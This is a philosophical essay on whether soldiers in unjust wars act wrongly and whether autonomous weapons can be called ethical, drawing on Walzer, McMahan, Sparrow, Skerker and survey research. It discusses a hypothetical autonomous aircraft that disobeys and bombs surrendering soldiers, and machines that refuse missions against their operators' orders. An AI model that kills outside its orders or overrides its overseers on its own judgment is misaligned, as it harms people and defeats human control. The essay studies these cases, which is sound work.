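The philosopher David Estlund argues that some states deserve their soldiers' obedience even when those states are mistaken. He thinks that if a state uses proper procedures to examine whether a war is just, a soldier would be wrong to override its decision with his own. If the war turns out to be unjust, the soldier was, in Estlund's view, still permitted to fight in it because he was following orders.

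We don't want prison guards to retry every inmate, and a guard who locks up a wrongly convicted man after a fair trial has probably done his duty. McMahan accepts that valuable institutions, including courts and armies, cannot work if their members obey only when they agree. He calls the argument forceful, but he thinks no institution can make some acts permissible, such as executing a person whom the executioner knows to be innocent. In his view, killing people who are defending their country against aggression is another such act. If a good institution makes a terrible mistake, its own members should suffer the consequences, not the people it attacks.

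He grants that an institutional duty might occasionally be strong enough to justify fighting in an unjust war, though he regards this as hypothetical. In such a case, soldiers on both sides could be justified in fighting, which would be close to Walzer's equality.

Barry and Christie doubt that the procedures real states use to go to war are reliable enough for Estlund's argument. They also think that following an order cannot absolve a soldier who knows he is committing a grave wrong. Estlund's position is strongest when the soldier doesn't know this and his government has been open and careful. But it cannot support a rule for all soldiers, because many aggressors are dictatorships where nobody was allowed to ask whether the war was just.

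Others appeal to the group. Christopher Kutz argues that when people act together in politics, their group can permit them to use violence that none of them would be permitted to use alone, except in wars that are outright criminal. Barry and Christie reply that creating a new political order, which is Kutz's idea of a political goal, can itself be criminal. One might add that groups cannot normally authorise harm to outsiders. Appeals to the group can also count against equality. Noam Zohar thinks defenders may kill blameless invaders because the invaders belong to a collective aggressor.

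### Have soldiers agreed to it?

Thomas Hurka defends equality by arguing that soldiers who enlist freely accept that their enemies may permissibly kill them. Yitzhak Benbaji compares war to boxing. A boxer gives up his right not to be punched when he enters the ring and gains permission to punch his opponent. If the rules of war are fair and benefit both sides, he argues, soldiers tacitly accept a similar exchange. (Whether a machine could be party to such an exchange is a separate problem.)

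This would explain why the permission is equal and why it depends on following the rules. But Hurka's version barely covers conscripts, who have not freely enlisted. And volunteers who enlist to defend their country accept a risk of attack, but that doesn't mean they permit it, just as someone who walks home through a dangerous neighbourhood doesn't permit a mugging.

The boxing comparison has similar problems. Barry and Christie observe that boxers usually sign contracts, and that even in informal sparring they touch gloves to show they are ready. A country under attack is more like a man having a picnic in the ring with his family when a boxer starts hitting him. Fighting back does not mean he has agreed to a match.

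Benbaji could answer that soldiers benefit from the rules even if they never chose the war, since the fighting would be far more savage without those rules. That benefit is a reason for both armies to follow the rules once they are fighting, but it doesn't show that the invaded country agreed to let the invader kill its soldiers.

### Barry and Christie's qualified equality

Barry and Christie think both Walzer and McMahan go too far. They argue against McMahan with a New York case from 1962, *People v. Young*. Young saw two middle-aged men struggling with a youth, reasonably took it for an assault and went to help. The men were plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them broke a leg. McMahan's test would make Young liable to some defensive harm because he was responsible for an unjust threat. Barry and Christie find it hard to believe that he lost any of his rights by doing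 what we would want a brave bystander to do.

Some soldiers are like Young. An indoctrinated North Korean soldier might have every reason to think he is defending his country when his side has actually attacked. On Barry and Christie's view, such a soldier isn't liable to be killed. They treat coercion differently, because a soldier who fights under threat may know he is doing wrong.

Jonathan Quong tries to show that blameless soldiers can still be liable. In his example, a regime convinces young soldiers that a village of innocent civilians is a terrorist camp, and peacekeepers can save the villagers only by killing the soldiers. Surely the peacekeepers may kill them. Barry and Christie reply that the killing is permissible if it would save more people than it killed, even if the soldiers have kept all their rights. They also suspect that the example is persuasive partly because the victims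 are defenceless civilians. If the victims were soldiers too, it would be less obvious that the deceived side should bear the harm.

Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to kill each other, whereas Barry and Christie hold that some soldiers on both sides have kept their right not to be killed. Their view makes a just war harder to justify and does nothing to justify an unjust one. If the invaders in the convoy are blameless, the defender's strike kills people who are not liable, so it needs a strong justification as the lesser evil. The invader's strike is still no easier to justify. Barry and Christie's view therefore gives little support to the governor's identical answers, because it implies that the right answer in both runs might be to hold fire.

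### Pacifists and realists

Pacifists would welcome much of this. Some believe it is always wrong to kill a person deliberately, so they would reject the bomb in both runs. Others accept that killing could be justified in principle but think real wars almost never meet the conditions for it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar raises a dilemma that strengthens the second kind of pacifism. If slight responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, many taxpayers and voters in the aggressor state are liable, and a theory meant to restrain killing would expose civilians to attack. If liability requires more responsibility, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable either, and even a just war kills huge numbers of people who have kept their right to life. McMahan replies that most civilians bear so little responsibility, and contribute so little to the war, that attacking them would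 be disproportionate. This seems right about taxpayers, but the pacifist can ask why it doesn't also protect a coerced conscript who has never hit a target.

Political realists would be more likely to dismiss the question. They think that states act for power and security, and that moral judgements have little or no place in deciding when to fight. They can still oppose a war, as Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known realists, opposed the American war in Vietnam. A realist could also want an ethical governor, since killing civilians creates new enemies and embarrasses allies.

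But realism doesn't support the claim that the invader's weapon is ethical, because a realist who praises the weapon's conduct is praising only its usefulness. McMahan points out that if the rules of war were only conventions of self-interest, with no morality of war beyond them, fighting for an unjust cause would be neither wrong nor morally permissible.

### Why the law treats both sides alike

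International law's treatment of soldiers is close to Walzer's view. A soldier who kills enemy soldiers within the laws of war commits no crime, even if his country is the aggressor. Additional Protocol I protects both sides alike, but its preamble states that nothing in the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions legitimises or authorises aggression. An invader therefore cannot cite its compliance with them as evidence that its war is lawful.

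Only leaders can commit the crime of aggression. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the accused must have been in a position to effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. This would cover a president or a senior general, but not an operator who launched a drone.

Human rights law gives the dead defenders more recognition. In paragraph 70 of its General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee says that a state automatically violates the right to life when its aggression causes deaths. The paragraph makes no exception for soldiers, so an invading state would violate the rights of the soldiers it killed even if its bomb hit a lawful military target. The Committee's comments are not binding, and this one concerns what states do, not what individual soldiers may do. The Committee also says elsewhere that force consistent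 with humanitarian law is, in general, not an arbitrary killing. Still, paragraph 70 is hard to reconcile with the idea that soldiers give up their right to life by resisting an invasion.

McMahan accepts, at least for now, the practical case for laws of war that treat both sides alike. He distinguishes these laws, which people should design to reduce suffering, from the "deep morality" of war. He also lists reasons not to punish soldiers merely for taking part. They often have no reliable authority to consult, and their own governments may punish them for refusing. The winner would decide who was guilty. No court could give a whole army fair trials, and soldiers who expected prison might refuse to surrender.

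His acceptance of equal laws is partly provisional. He thinks the law might punish a wider range of acts by unjust combatants if an impartial institution could rule during a war on which side was in the right. Even today, the law could declare participation in an unjust war illegal without punishing it, which might persuade some people not to fight.

Walzer objects that people accept limits in war only if the limits match their sense of what is right, however useful they are. McMahan answers that armies have largely obeyed the ban on poison gas, though gas confined to a battlefield is not obviously worse than artillery. But he admits he does not know what to say if soldiers would follow the rules only when they believed them to be the deep morality of war.

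Someone who programs a weapon to obey the laws of war is therefore implementing rules that Walzer and McMahan both want armies to obey. Both would prefer an invader that spares the hospital. But if the program approves the convoy strike, Walzer can conclude that the strike is morally permissible, provided the program has applied the rules well. McMahan would conclude only that nobody should go to prison for it.

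### What the public thinks

Both philosophers have sometimes appealed to common sense. Even McMahan wrote in 2004 that ordinary morality supports the traditional view of soldiers, because nobody regards them as murderers for killing enemy soldiers in an unjust war. Researchers have since tested whether the public agrees.

For *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed a representative sample of 750 American adults. Each person read one of five hypothetical news articles about a conflict, according to Stanford News (2019). The participants judged soldiers in an unjust war to be less ethical than soldiers in a just one, even when both behaved identically on the battlefield. McMahan reports in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* that the participants also tended not to treat duress as an excuse and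 to think it justifiable to punish soldiers who act in ways that revisionists consider wrong.

So most of them rejected Walzer's equality, but they were harsher on soldiers fighting an unjust war than McMahan, who takes duress seriously and opposes punishing soldiers merely for fighting. They were also more forgiving of soldiers on the just side. Sagan told Stanford News that Americans give "moral license to anybody that they think is fighting on a just side". He thought this helped explain public support for pardoning American soldiers convicted of war crimes.

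In *A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war*, the psychologists Watkins and Goodwin (2019) reported a large set of experiments on the same question, with US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. When they explained the principle of combatant equality, more than half the participants endorsed it, according to Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality*. But participants didn't apply the principle consistently. When they judged particular soldiers, the justice of the soldiers' cause influenced their verdicts.

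Two related studies suggest that people still accept some traditional rules. Watkins and Laham (2020), in *The principle of discrimination*, asked 300 and then 229 Mechanical Turk workers about soldiers and civilians who killed or died in war. In the second study, one side was clearly just and the other unjust. The justness of a side did not appear to change how participants morally distinguished soldiers from civilians, although they viewed everyone on the just side more favourably.

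All these participants were American, and most judged imaginary or simplified cases from a safe distance. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) advises replicating Sagan and Valentino's survey before drawing broad conclusions from it. *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) suggests that different questions might give different results, especially if they invited people to apply the golden rule. For example, someone who would want her own captured brother to be safe may reconsider punishing every prisoner from the unjust side.

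Public opinion can settle some smaller disputes. If most people reject the moral equality of combatants in practice, philosophers can't defend it by saying that everyone believes it. Opinion also matters to Walzer's worry that soldiers may not obey rules that conflict with their sense of right. But it cannot show who is liable to be killed. Anyone who uses Sagan and Valentino's survey to prove that the invader's soldiers do wrong should explain why it doesn't also prove that soldiers with a just cause may get away with war crimes, which Walzer and McMahan both deny.

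## What changes when the fighter is a machine?

Philosophers who argue about soldiers in unjust wars are thinking of people who risk death, believe what their governments tell them and face prison if they refuse to fight. None of this is true of the invader's aircraft. Someone who agrees with Walzer that the invading conscript does nothing wrong still has to ask whether the reasons for that view apply when the army sends a machine instead.

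### Self-defence

A conscript who shoots at a gun crew can say that the crew was about to kill him. An unmanned aircraft has no life to lose, and people may not normally kill to protect property. For example, the owner of a delivery drone may not shoot a man who is about to knock it down with a rock.

The invader can answer that its aircraft protects the soldiers in its column. The defenders' artillery threatens those soldiers, and on Walzer's account this makes the gunners legitimate targets. But if the column also consists of machines, the gunners threaten nobody, at least until they can hit the operators' bases. By Walzer's own test, they would then seem not to be legitimate targets. He could reply that soldiers are a dangerous class of people whatever they are shooting at, but it is hard to say whom they endanger if the enemy has sent only machines.

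According to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), the legal theorist Paul Kahn holds that combatants have a right to injure each other only while both are at risk. Simpson and Müller think other philosophers have answered him convincingly. Awkwardly, under his condition, a country that could stop an invasion from a safe distance would have to expose its own people to danger first.

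On McMahan's view, replacing the soldier with a machine changes much less. If the invaders are liable to be killed, the defenders may send an uncrewed aircraft against them just as they may send a pilot. The invaders had no permission to kill the defenders, and they don't gain it by using a machine.

*Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) describes two traditions that help explain this difference. In one, derived from Thomas Aquinas, the morality of a killing depends largely on the killer's intentions. In the other, it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack. A weapon without intentions is a serious problem for the first tradition but need not be one for the second.

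### Who has the excuse?

A soldier's excuses of ignorance, duress or loyalty don't apply to the aircraft, because nobody can sensibly blame it. The operator who launches it may still need those excuses. She may believe her government's lies, expect a prison sentence if she refuses, or feel unable to abandon friends in the column.

Some of these excuses probably weaken with distance from the fighting. An operator who goes home every evening has more chance to read about the war than a soldier in a trench. She may also launch fifty aircraft in a week, and a threat that partly excuses firing a few shots excuses much less when the result is hundreds of deaths.

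Simpson and Müller mention that she might be justified, not merely excused. Yitzhak Benbaji argues for a moral division of labour between soldiers and their superiors. If he is right, a soldier low in the chain of command might be justified in launching such a weapon on proper orders even if the army ought not to use it. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that this is controversial.

Using machines has one clear moral advantage for the people under attack. Defenders don't owe an uncrewed aircraft the restraint that McMahan thinks they may owe conscripts. Shooting it down also doesn't kill a young soldier, although the gunners it attacks are still people.

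### An agreement that leaves machines out

Benbaji's comparison with boxing raised the question of whether a machine could take part in an exchange of rights between soldiers. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) argue that it could not, and they think this explains why so many people find killing by robots grotesque. Their argument builds on the moral equality of combatants, which some of the three accept, but they do not try to persuade people who reject it.

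They begin with the police, arguing that everyone has a duty to support just institutions that protect other people's rights. Part of that duty is to give up certain claims against officials who follow the rules, which permits the officials to do things that would otherwise wrong us. So an officer who follows the rules does not violate an innocent suspect's rights by arresting her. Even a tourist owes this cooperation to the police of the country she is visiting.

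Skerker and colleagues treat enlisting in an army similarly. In taking on the role, a volunteer gives up his claim not to be targeted by enemy soldiers. He gives it up only to soldiers who obey the rules of conduct and represent a "basically just" state, one that largely respects its inhabitants' rights and enforces the law fairly. Those soldiers give up the same claim against him, so each side may shoot at the other. Both sides have this permission because no international authority can say definitively which of them has a just cause.

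No soldier expressly agrees to this. It is a model of what the role involves. Even in this model, the soldier keeps his right to life against everyone else, so an ordinary civilian who shot him would normally wrong him.

The argument then turns to who can receive such a permission. Skerker and colleagues say that only someone capable of having duties can, and they give ten conditions. The first five concern responsibility for one's actions, and the rest concern moral maturity:

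1. She can act voluntarily and intentionally.
2. She is physically free to act or hold back.
3. She has a basic understanding of how her actions affect people and things.
4. She can form an intention and carry it out.
5. She can form intentions in response to reasons.
6. She can largely control her impulses.
7. She has interests that matter morally.
8. She appreciates the rights and duties that bear on her own and others' interests.
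9. She can judge when duty requires her to restrain the pursuit of her interests.
10. She can weigh whether to exercise a right when doing so would affect others.

A landlord shows the last of these capacities when she delays evicting a seriously ill tenant, even though the law allows the eviction. A small boy who holds back from hitting his brother because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet morally mature.

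Skerker and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, a machine that distinguishes targets, recognises surrender and acts just as a responsible agent would. They set aside the condition about impulses, because robots have none of the relevant kind, and the one about exercising rights, because whether a machine can have a right to kill is the question at issue. They still think the machine would fail, because it could follow a rule against shooting prisoners and a rule for matching shirts with ties but could not understand that only the first is a moral rule.

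To understand that, they argue, the machine would need to grasp the value of human life. An adult can appreciate how much another person's life matters to him because she knows that she will die and cares about the projects she has worked hard on, which have made her who she is. A machine that neither fears death nor enjoys life lacks this basis. In this respect it is worse off than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. This part of the argument assumes that the machine feels nothing, as Skerker and colleagues strongly suspect.

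If they are right, enemy soldiers cannot have given the machine permission to kill them, and the officer who launches it cannot transfer her own permission to it. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant see her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot let his seven-year-old daughter negotiate for him. So the officer wrongs the soldiers the machine kills, even if it obeys every rule of conduct. She would wrong them in the same way if she sent trained dogs or children to kill them.

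Civilians have a similar complaint. On this model, they accept the risk of proportionate collateral harm only from people who can understand what they are putting at risk. Skerker and colleagues would say that an officer and a machine perform different actions even if they strike the same building with the same number of expected civilian deaths.

This is a particular problem for the invader, because moral equality was its soldiers' best defence. On this account, an invader that replaces its soldiers with machines loses that defence, even if it counts as a basically just state.

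But the argument implies that the defenders' aircraft would wrong the invading soldiers too, because those soldiers never gave a machine permission to kill them either. This is hard to accept, since a volunteer who joins an invasion and dies in an attack by the defenders' aircraft seems to have little ground to complain that a machine was flying it. McMahan would say that the volunteer made himself liable to attack when he took part, and that no agreement is necessary. The argument is therefore much more persuasive to people who already think that soldiers' permission to kill comes from an exchange of rights. It also covers only volunteers, since Skerker and colleagues do not give the more complex argument that they say conscripts require. They leave open whether saving many lives could outweigh the wrong.

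### Is the machine only a means?

A soldier's rifle doesn't need the enemy's permission to kill him, because the soldier does the targeting and the rifle is only a means. If the same is true of an autonomous weapon, the agreement between soldiers covers it after all.

Skerker and colleagues consider this objection as a dilemma. If the machine is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is just a weapon, and the officer kills with it. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their claims to it as they do to one another.

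They concede the point about simple weapons. For sophisticated ones, they distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an *empirical* mistake. If he identifies the right target but hits a bystander because he is exhausted, his mistake is *practical*. If he has all the facts and still decides that destroying one truck is worth forty civilian lives, he makes a *moral* mistake. A machine might follow the rules better than soldiers do just by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, so following them well would not prove that it was a moral agent.

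That is a good answer to half of the dilemma. But if the machine isn't a moral agent, it's unclear why we should say the machine, rather than the officer, targets anyone. Skerker and colleagues reply that it selects people to attack by itself, which gives it an intermediate kind of agency. Leveringhaus is unconvinced that this matters morally. He thinks the person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers has decided to kill, and the weapon makes only a "micro-choice" among them. Likewise, an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions doesn't choose which of the soldiers there will die.

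Arkin's ethical governor looks much more like a means than an agent, because a person accepts each order to attack before launch. A weapon whose criteria for a target changed as it learned from the fighting would be harder to describe as a means. Sparrow (2016) observes in *Robots and respect* that the more advocates praise such a weapon for making complex decisions without people, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out someone's intention.

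The philosopher Michael Robillard attributes the killing to the designers, because the weapon only follows conditional orders they wrote. Skerker and colleagues answer that a soldier's moral relationship is with whoever decides to use the weapon. If that relationship included designers, an enemy could attack an elderly engineer for having worked on an aircraft thirty years earlier.

### Acting for the right reasons

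A sniper who shoots an enemy officer because he hates the officer's religion may break no rule of conduct, but many people would still think he did something wrong. Motives have long mattered in just war theory. States are supposed to go to war with the right intention, and Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his actions.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) suggest that people are averse to autonomous weapons partly because they worry that machines cannot act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, which probably require some form of consciousness. If the machine has no consciousness, it cannot spare a prisoner because his life matters or attack a gun because the gun threatens a town. It can only do what someone acting for those reasons would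 do.

As Skerker and colleagues point out, this objection can also favor machines, because a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act out of hatred or greed either. It fails if soldiers must have good motives, but always passes if they need only avoid bad ones. If most soldiers kill from bad motives, which is an empirical question, replacing them with machines might even be an improvement. Skerker and colleagues think their own argument avoids this problem because it bases the permission to kill on a capacity to act for moral reasons, which the hateful sniper has even when he doesn't use it.

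In an unjust war, the machine's lack of motives does little to excuse the invader. The government that sent it still has a motive, such as annexing a province, just as a burglar who uses a crowbar still has a motive for stealing.

### Who answers for the deaths?

In a 2007 article, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the autonomous aircraft's attack.

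The designers built a system that learns, so they could not predict or control what it did. The commander gave it orders, but she is no more responsible for its disobedience than she would be for a human subordinate's. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. But a machine that could suffer would probably matter morally in its own right, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would bring no moral gain. Sparrow thinks waging war justly requires that someone be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies may not use such weapons.

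The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes what he says about the machine. It argues that military robots will make mistakes and that a useful one would have to respond appropriately to blame. But a robot could correct its behaviour after criticism without deserving that criticism.

Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who has too little autonomy to be fully responsible but perhaps enough to make it unfair to blame someone else. Simpson and Müller, who concentrate on the commander, think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent. People who send out a machine they know to be unreliable are likewise responsible for what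 it does.

Leveringhaus agrees, and adds that states can pay compensation even when it is difficult to blame an individual. The United States compensated Afghan families after a staff sergeant left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage that nobody had ordered.

Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains. If a bridge collapses because of rain so heavy that engineers expect it only once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building every bridge to withstand such rain would be a waste. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its *tolerance level*. A weapon that met its tolerance level might still kill, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

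That would be monstrous if the weapon protected the attacker's soldiers by shifting risk onto civilians. Simpson and Müller explore the problem with policies for a population of 20 million people, several of them taken from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
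| Reduce it for 19 million people, raise it for 1 million | 1 in 19 million; 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Remove it for 10 million people, reduce it for the rest | None; 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths saves more people than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of everyone else. The policy with 10 expected deaths also distributes the risk unequally, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like the 10-death policy, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than they do from human troops.

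They therefore set two conditions for autonomous weapons. A civilian's risk of unjust death from a force that includes these weapons must be lower than from an all-human force, and as low as technology can feasibly make it. They want governments to test and license the weapons against these conditions rather than ban them.

This is a strong answer to Sparrow, but it depends on using a human army as the baseline. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a dam that might burst but still makes a valley safer from floods. The council that builds the dam doesn't cause the rain, whereas an invader causes both the danger from the war and the danger from the weapon. Sparrow similarly argues in his 2016 article that civilians may rationally prefer robots to badly trained nineteen-year-olds with guns, but that their consent is coerced if the attacker offers them only those two options.

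Simpson and Müller stay neutral about who is liable to be killed and say that readers can adapt their account to either theory. Adapting it to McMahan's would change it drastically, because on his theory the defending gunners are generally not liable. Their deaths would count as wrongful, and the better the invader's aircraft became at hitting them, the more wrongful deaths it would cause.

### Respect for the enemy

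In 2016, Sparrow made a different argument, based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject". An attacker who distinguishes soldiers from civilians meets this requirement in a minimal way, because he acknowledges that the people in front of him might have had a right to be left alone. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, in some fundamental sense no person decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful.

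He sees that this is weak because it treats the robot as the killer, and many autonomous weapons will probably have no agency at all. If the robot is a tool, the relationship that matters is between the target and the officer who launches the robot. She doesn't know exactly whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away.

So Sparrow appeals to convention instead. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared attitudes. Sparrow thinks public hostility to killer robots shows that most people regard sending one to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. If so, using the robots this way is disrespectful, and states have grounds to ban them as evil in themselves.

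In a reply to Sparrow also titled *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the contrast with accepted weapons illusory. They also argue that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expects machines to kill fewer civilians, sending the machines fits our ordinary understanding of respect. That is plausible for the civilians, but it doesn't directly answer a complaint on behalf of the soldiers the machines are sent to kill. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow makes this objection in his rejoinder. They are not persuaded, and point out that weapons widely considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a missile fired by a robot need not cause more suffering than one fired from a helicopter.

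In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow acknowledges that this category is hard to define. Landmines are not always indiscriminate, for example, because an army can fence off and mark a minefield. Some accepted weapons also cause terrible suffering.

Conventions can also change. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to military robots as they got used to supermarket self-checkouts, and they note that few people now consider artillery disrespectful. Sparrow can point to chemical weapons, which many people once thought legitimate but later rejected. These examples don't show which way opinion about robots will go.

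Leveringhaus gives a more modest account of what is lost. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy sometimes doesn't, out of pity or mercy. Once someone has launched an autonomous weapon that needs no further human approval, nobody is there to change their mind. He doesn't think the enemy has a right to this mercy, so saving enough lives could justify giving it up, but he puts the burden of proof on the weapon's defenders. His account also avoids a problem with the argument from respect, which is that a pilot who thinks hard about a gunner's humanity and then kills him to take his town hasn't shown him much respect either.

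### What the public objects to

Sparrow's fallback argument depends on why people dislike these weapons. Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 survey that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed them. Michael Horowitz later ran an experiment in which he asked some participants to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and he concluded that opposition was less firm than it had seemed. Carpenter criticises his experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

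Some respondents to such surveys gave reasons much like the philosophers'. One, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, wrote, "A person knows they are hurting others." The site found no evidence that Americans believe Arkin's opposite argument, that removing emotion would reduce war crimes.

In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) gave US citizens descriptions of a strike that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous it was, the less the participants approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it. But they blamed the commanders and operators just as much as when the weapon was less autonomous. Ordinary people evidently don't see a responsibility gap, but Sparrow claims that such blame would be unfair, and a survey cannot settle that.

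In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another experiment with American participants, the same researchers then examined what caused the aversion. Their institute's summary, *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, reports that opposition depended on how error-prone people thought the weapons were. When the robot in the scenario was less likely to misidentify targets, participants quickly came to favour it. Mentioning command responsibility or the indignity of automated killing had little effect.

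This is awkward for Sparrow because if people mainly fear mistakes, their hostility doesn't show that they consider the weapons disrespectful. He could reply that reminding people about dignity changes little if they already have it in mind. But then it is strange that a lower error rate wins them over so easily.

A newer experiment suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Americans. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks affected opinion similarly in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Both enemies are in the wrong, so the comparison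 doesn't show how people would judge the same weapon if an aggressor used it.

Attitudes also depend on what rivals do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for war and 39% supported it, but their views changed if they thought another country was building them. A shared sense of what respect requires would be a weak basis for a ban if it lasted only until a rival built the weapon.

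### Tool or agent?

Anyone who calls an autonomous weapon ethical has to decide whether it is a tool. If it is, a person does the killing, and most of the objections about permission and respect lose their force. But a saw with a good guard is "safe" because it seldom causes certain injuries, and the weapon would be "ethical" only in that sense. Whether the killing is right would still depend on the people who use the weapon, and they have to answer for why they are fighting as well as what they target.

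Placing the weapon somewhere between a tool and an agent doesn't help its defenders. Skerker and colleagues imagine such a machine, and in their view it is too independent for its killings to count as the officer's, yet it cannot hold a permission of its own.

The remaining claim is that the weapon is a moral agent. A moral agent must be able to recognise and weigh moral reasons, and it could hardly appreciate the value of a gunner's life without being able to ask why it should kill him. His being an enemy combatant is only the beginning of an answer, since he is a combatant because someone invaded his country, and Arkin's bounded morality excludes that fact by design.

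Traditional theorists may object that human soldiers can fight rightly without deciding whether their war is just. But soldiers are able to ask, and Walzer doesn't require them to decide, largely because they are under pressure and loyal to a political community. A machine that faces neither death nor prison and has no country of its own would need some other reason to leave the question to its commanders. If it can't ask what it is fighting for, it is hard to see why we should call it an agent.

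## Could a weapon, or its maker, refuse an unjust war?

Some soldiers refuse to fight because of what the war is for. Unlike a pacifist, who refuses every war, a *selective conscientious objector* would fight in some wars but refuses a particular one because he believes it is wrong. If the invader's aircraft could do the same, it might never have flown over the town, and people could call it ethical because of the task it accepted as well as how it carried out that task.

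### Objecting to one war

Courts have mostly been unsympathetic to selective objectors. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court heard the cases of two men who refused to fight in Vietnam. Guy Gillette said he would defend the United States or serve in a United Nations peacekeeping force. Louis Negre, a Catholic, believed his faith required him to tell just wars from unjust ones. The law exempted only people who opposed war in any form, and the Court ruled 8–1 against both men.

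Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion did not question their sincerity, but he worried about fairness, because objections to a particular war vary widely, often depend on political judgements and may lapse when events change. Officials sorting through thousands of them would probably favour articulate objectors. Israel's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 2002 from reservists who refused to serve in the occupied territories, partly because it feared that the army would split into units that each chose their own missions.

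A German case about military software went the other way. In 2003, Major Florian Pfaff stopped work on a military computer project because his superiors could not rule out that it would support the American war in Iraq. He had not been asked to fire a weapon or go near Iraq. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision and held that the constitution's protection of conscience covered his refusal.

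McMahan, who thinks that unjust combatants generally act wrongly even when they obey the rules of conduct, supports a legal right to selective objection. A state with a clearly good cause should lose few soldiers to such a right, but an aggressor might lose a large part of its army. The usual reply is that soldiers make mistakes too, and that some would refuse to fight in a just war.

Marshall's worries about fairness and sincerity don't apply to machines. But a human objector decides only for himself, and the army can send someone else, whereas a thousand aircraft running the same program will probably all refuse together.

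### Robots that refuse every war

*How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), by the philosopher Peter Asaro, starts from Walzer's theory of just war. Asaro found deep contradictions between the principles meant to govern war and people's intuitions about autonomous technology. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded that robot soldiers are neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under Walzer's theory. In a later interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), he said that ethical soldiers do not make a war ethical, and neither would ethical robots, because whether the war is just is a separate question. This point applies directly to Arkin's project.

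One could try to build a robot that judges whether a war is just. Ryan Tonkens proposes something simpler in *Should autonomous robots be pacifists?* (2013). He argues that if people create autonomous robots at all, they should program them not to kill humans intentionally and, by extension, not to take part in war or promote it.

He argues partly that people ought to be pacifists, and so ought not to build machines that kill on their behalf. But he thinks most of his reasons hold even if pacifism is false. Programmers choose a robot's values, so they cannot treat its willingness to kill as a fact of nature they must work around. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that lethal robots could comply with the laws of war and make fighting somewhat less inhumane, but he thinks this would not compensate for the harms that modern war reliably brings.

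A great practical advantage of Tonkens's robot is that it needs no information about who attacked whom. Engineers could build it today by leaving out the weapons. It could not kill for an invader, but someone would still have to decide whether carrying shells counts as taking part.

Making robots pacifist would hurt defenders. A town whose only anti-aircraft guns were pacifist could not fire at an invader's pilots. Tonkens could say that people should do whatever killing is necessary, but then the defender's soldiers would die doing work that a machine could have done. His proposal therefore appeals most to someone who already doubts that defensive wars are worth fighting. Anyone who thinks some wars are just will want a robot that refuses to fight only in unjust ones.

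### A key held by somebody else

Arkin's design already requires two keys to force an attack that the ethical governor has blocked, but the army holds both. If an outside body held a key to the whole mission, the weapon would stay locked until that body sent a coded authorisation for that war.

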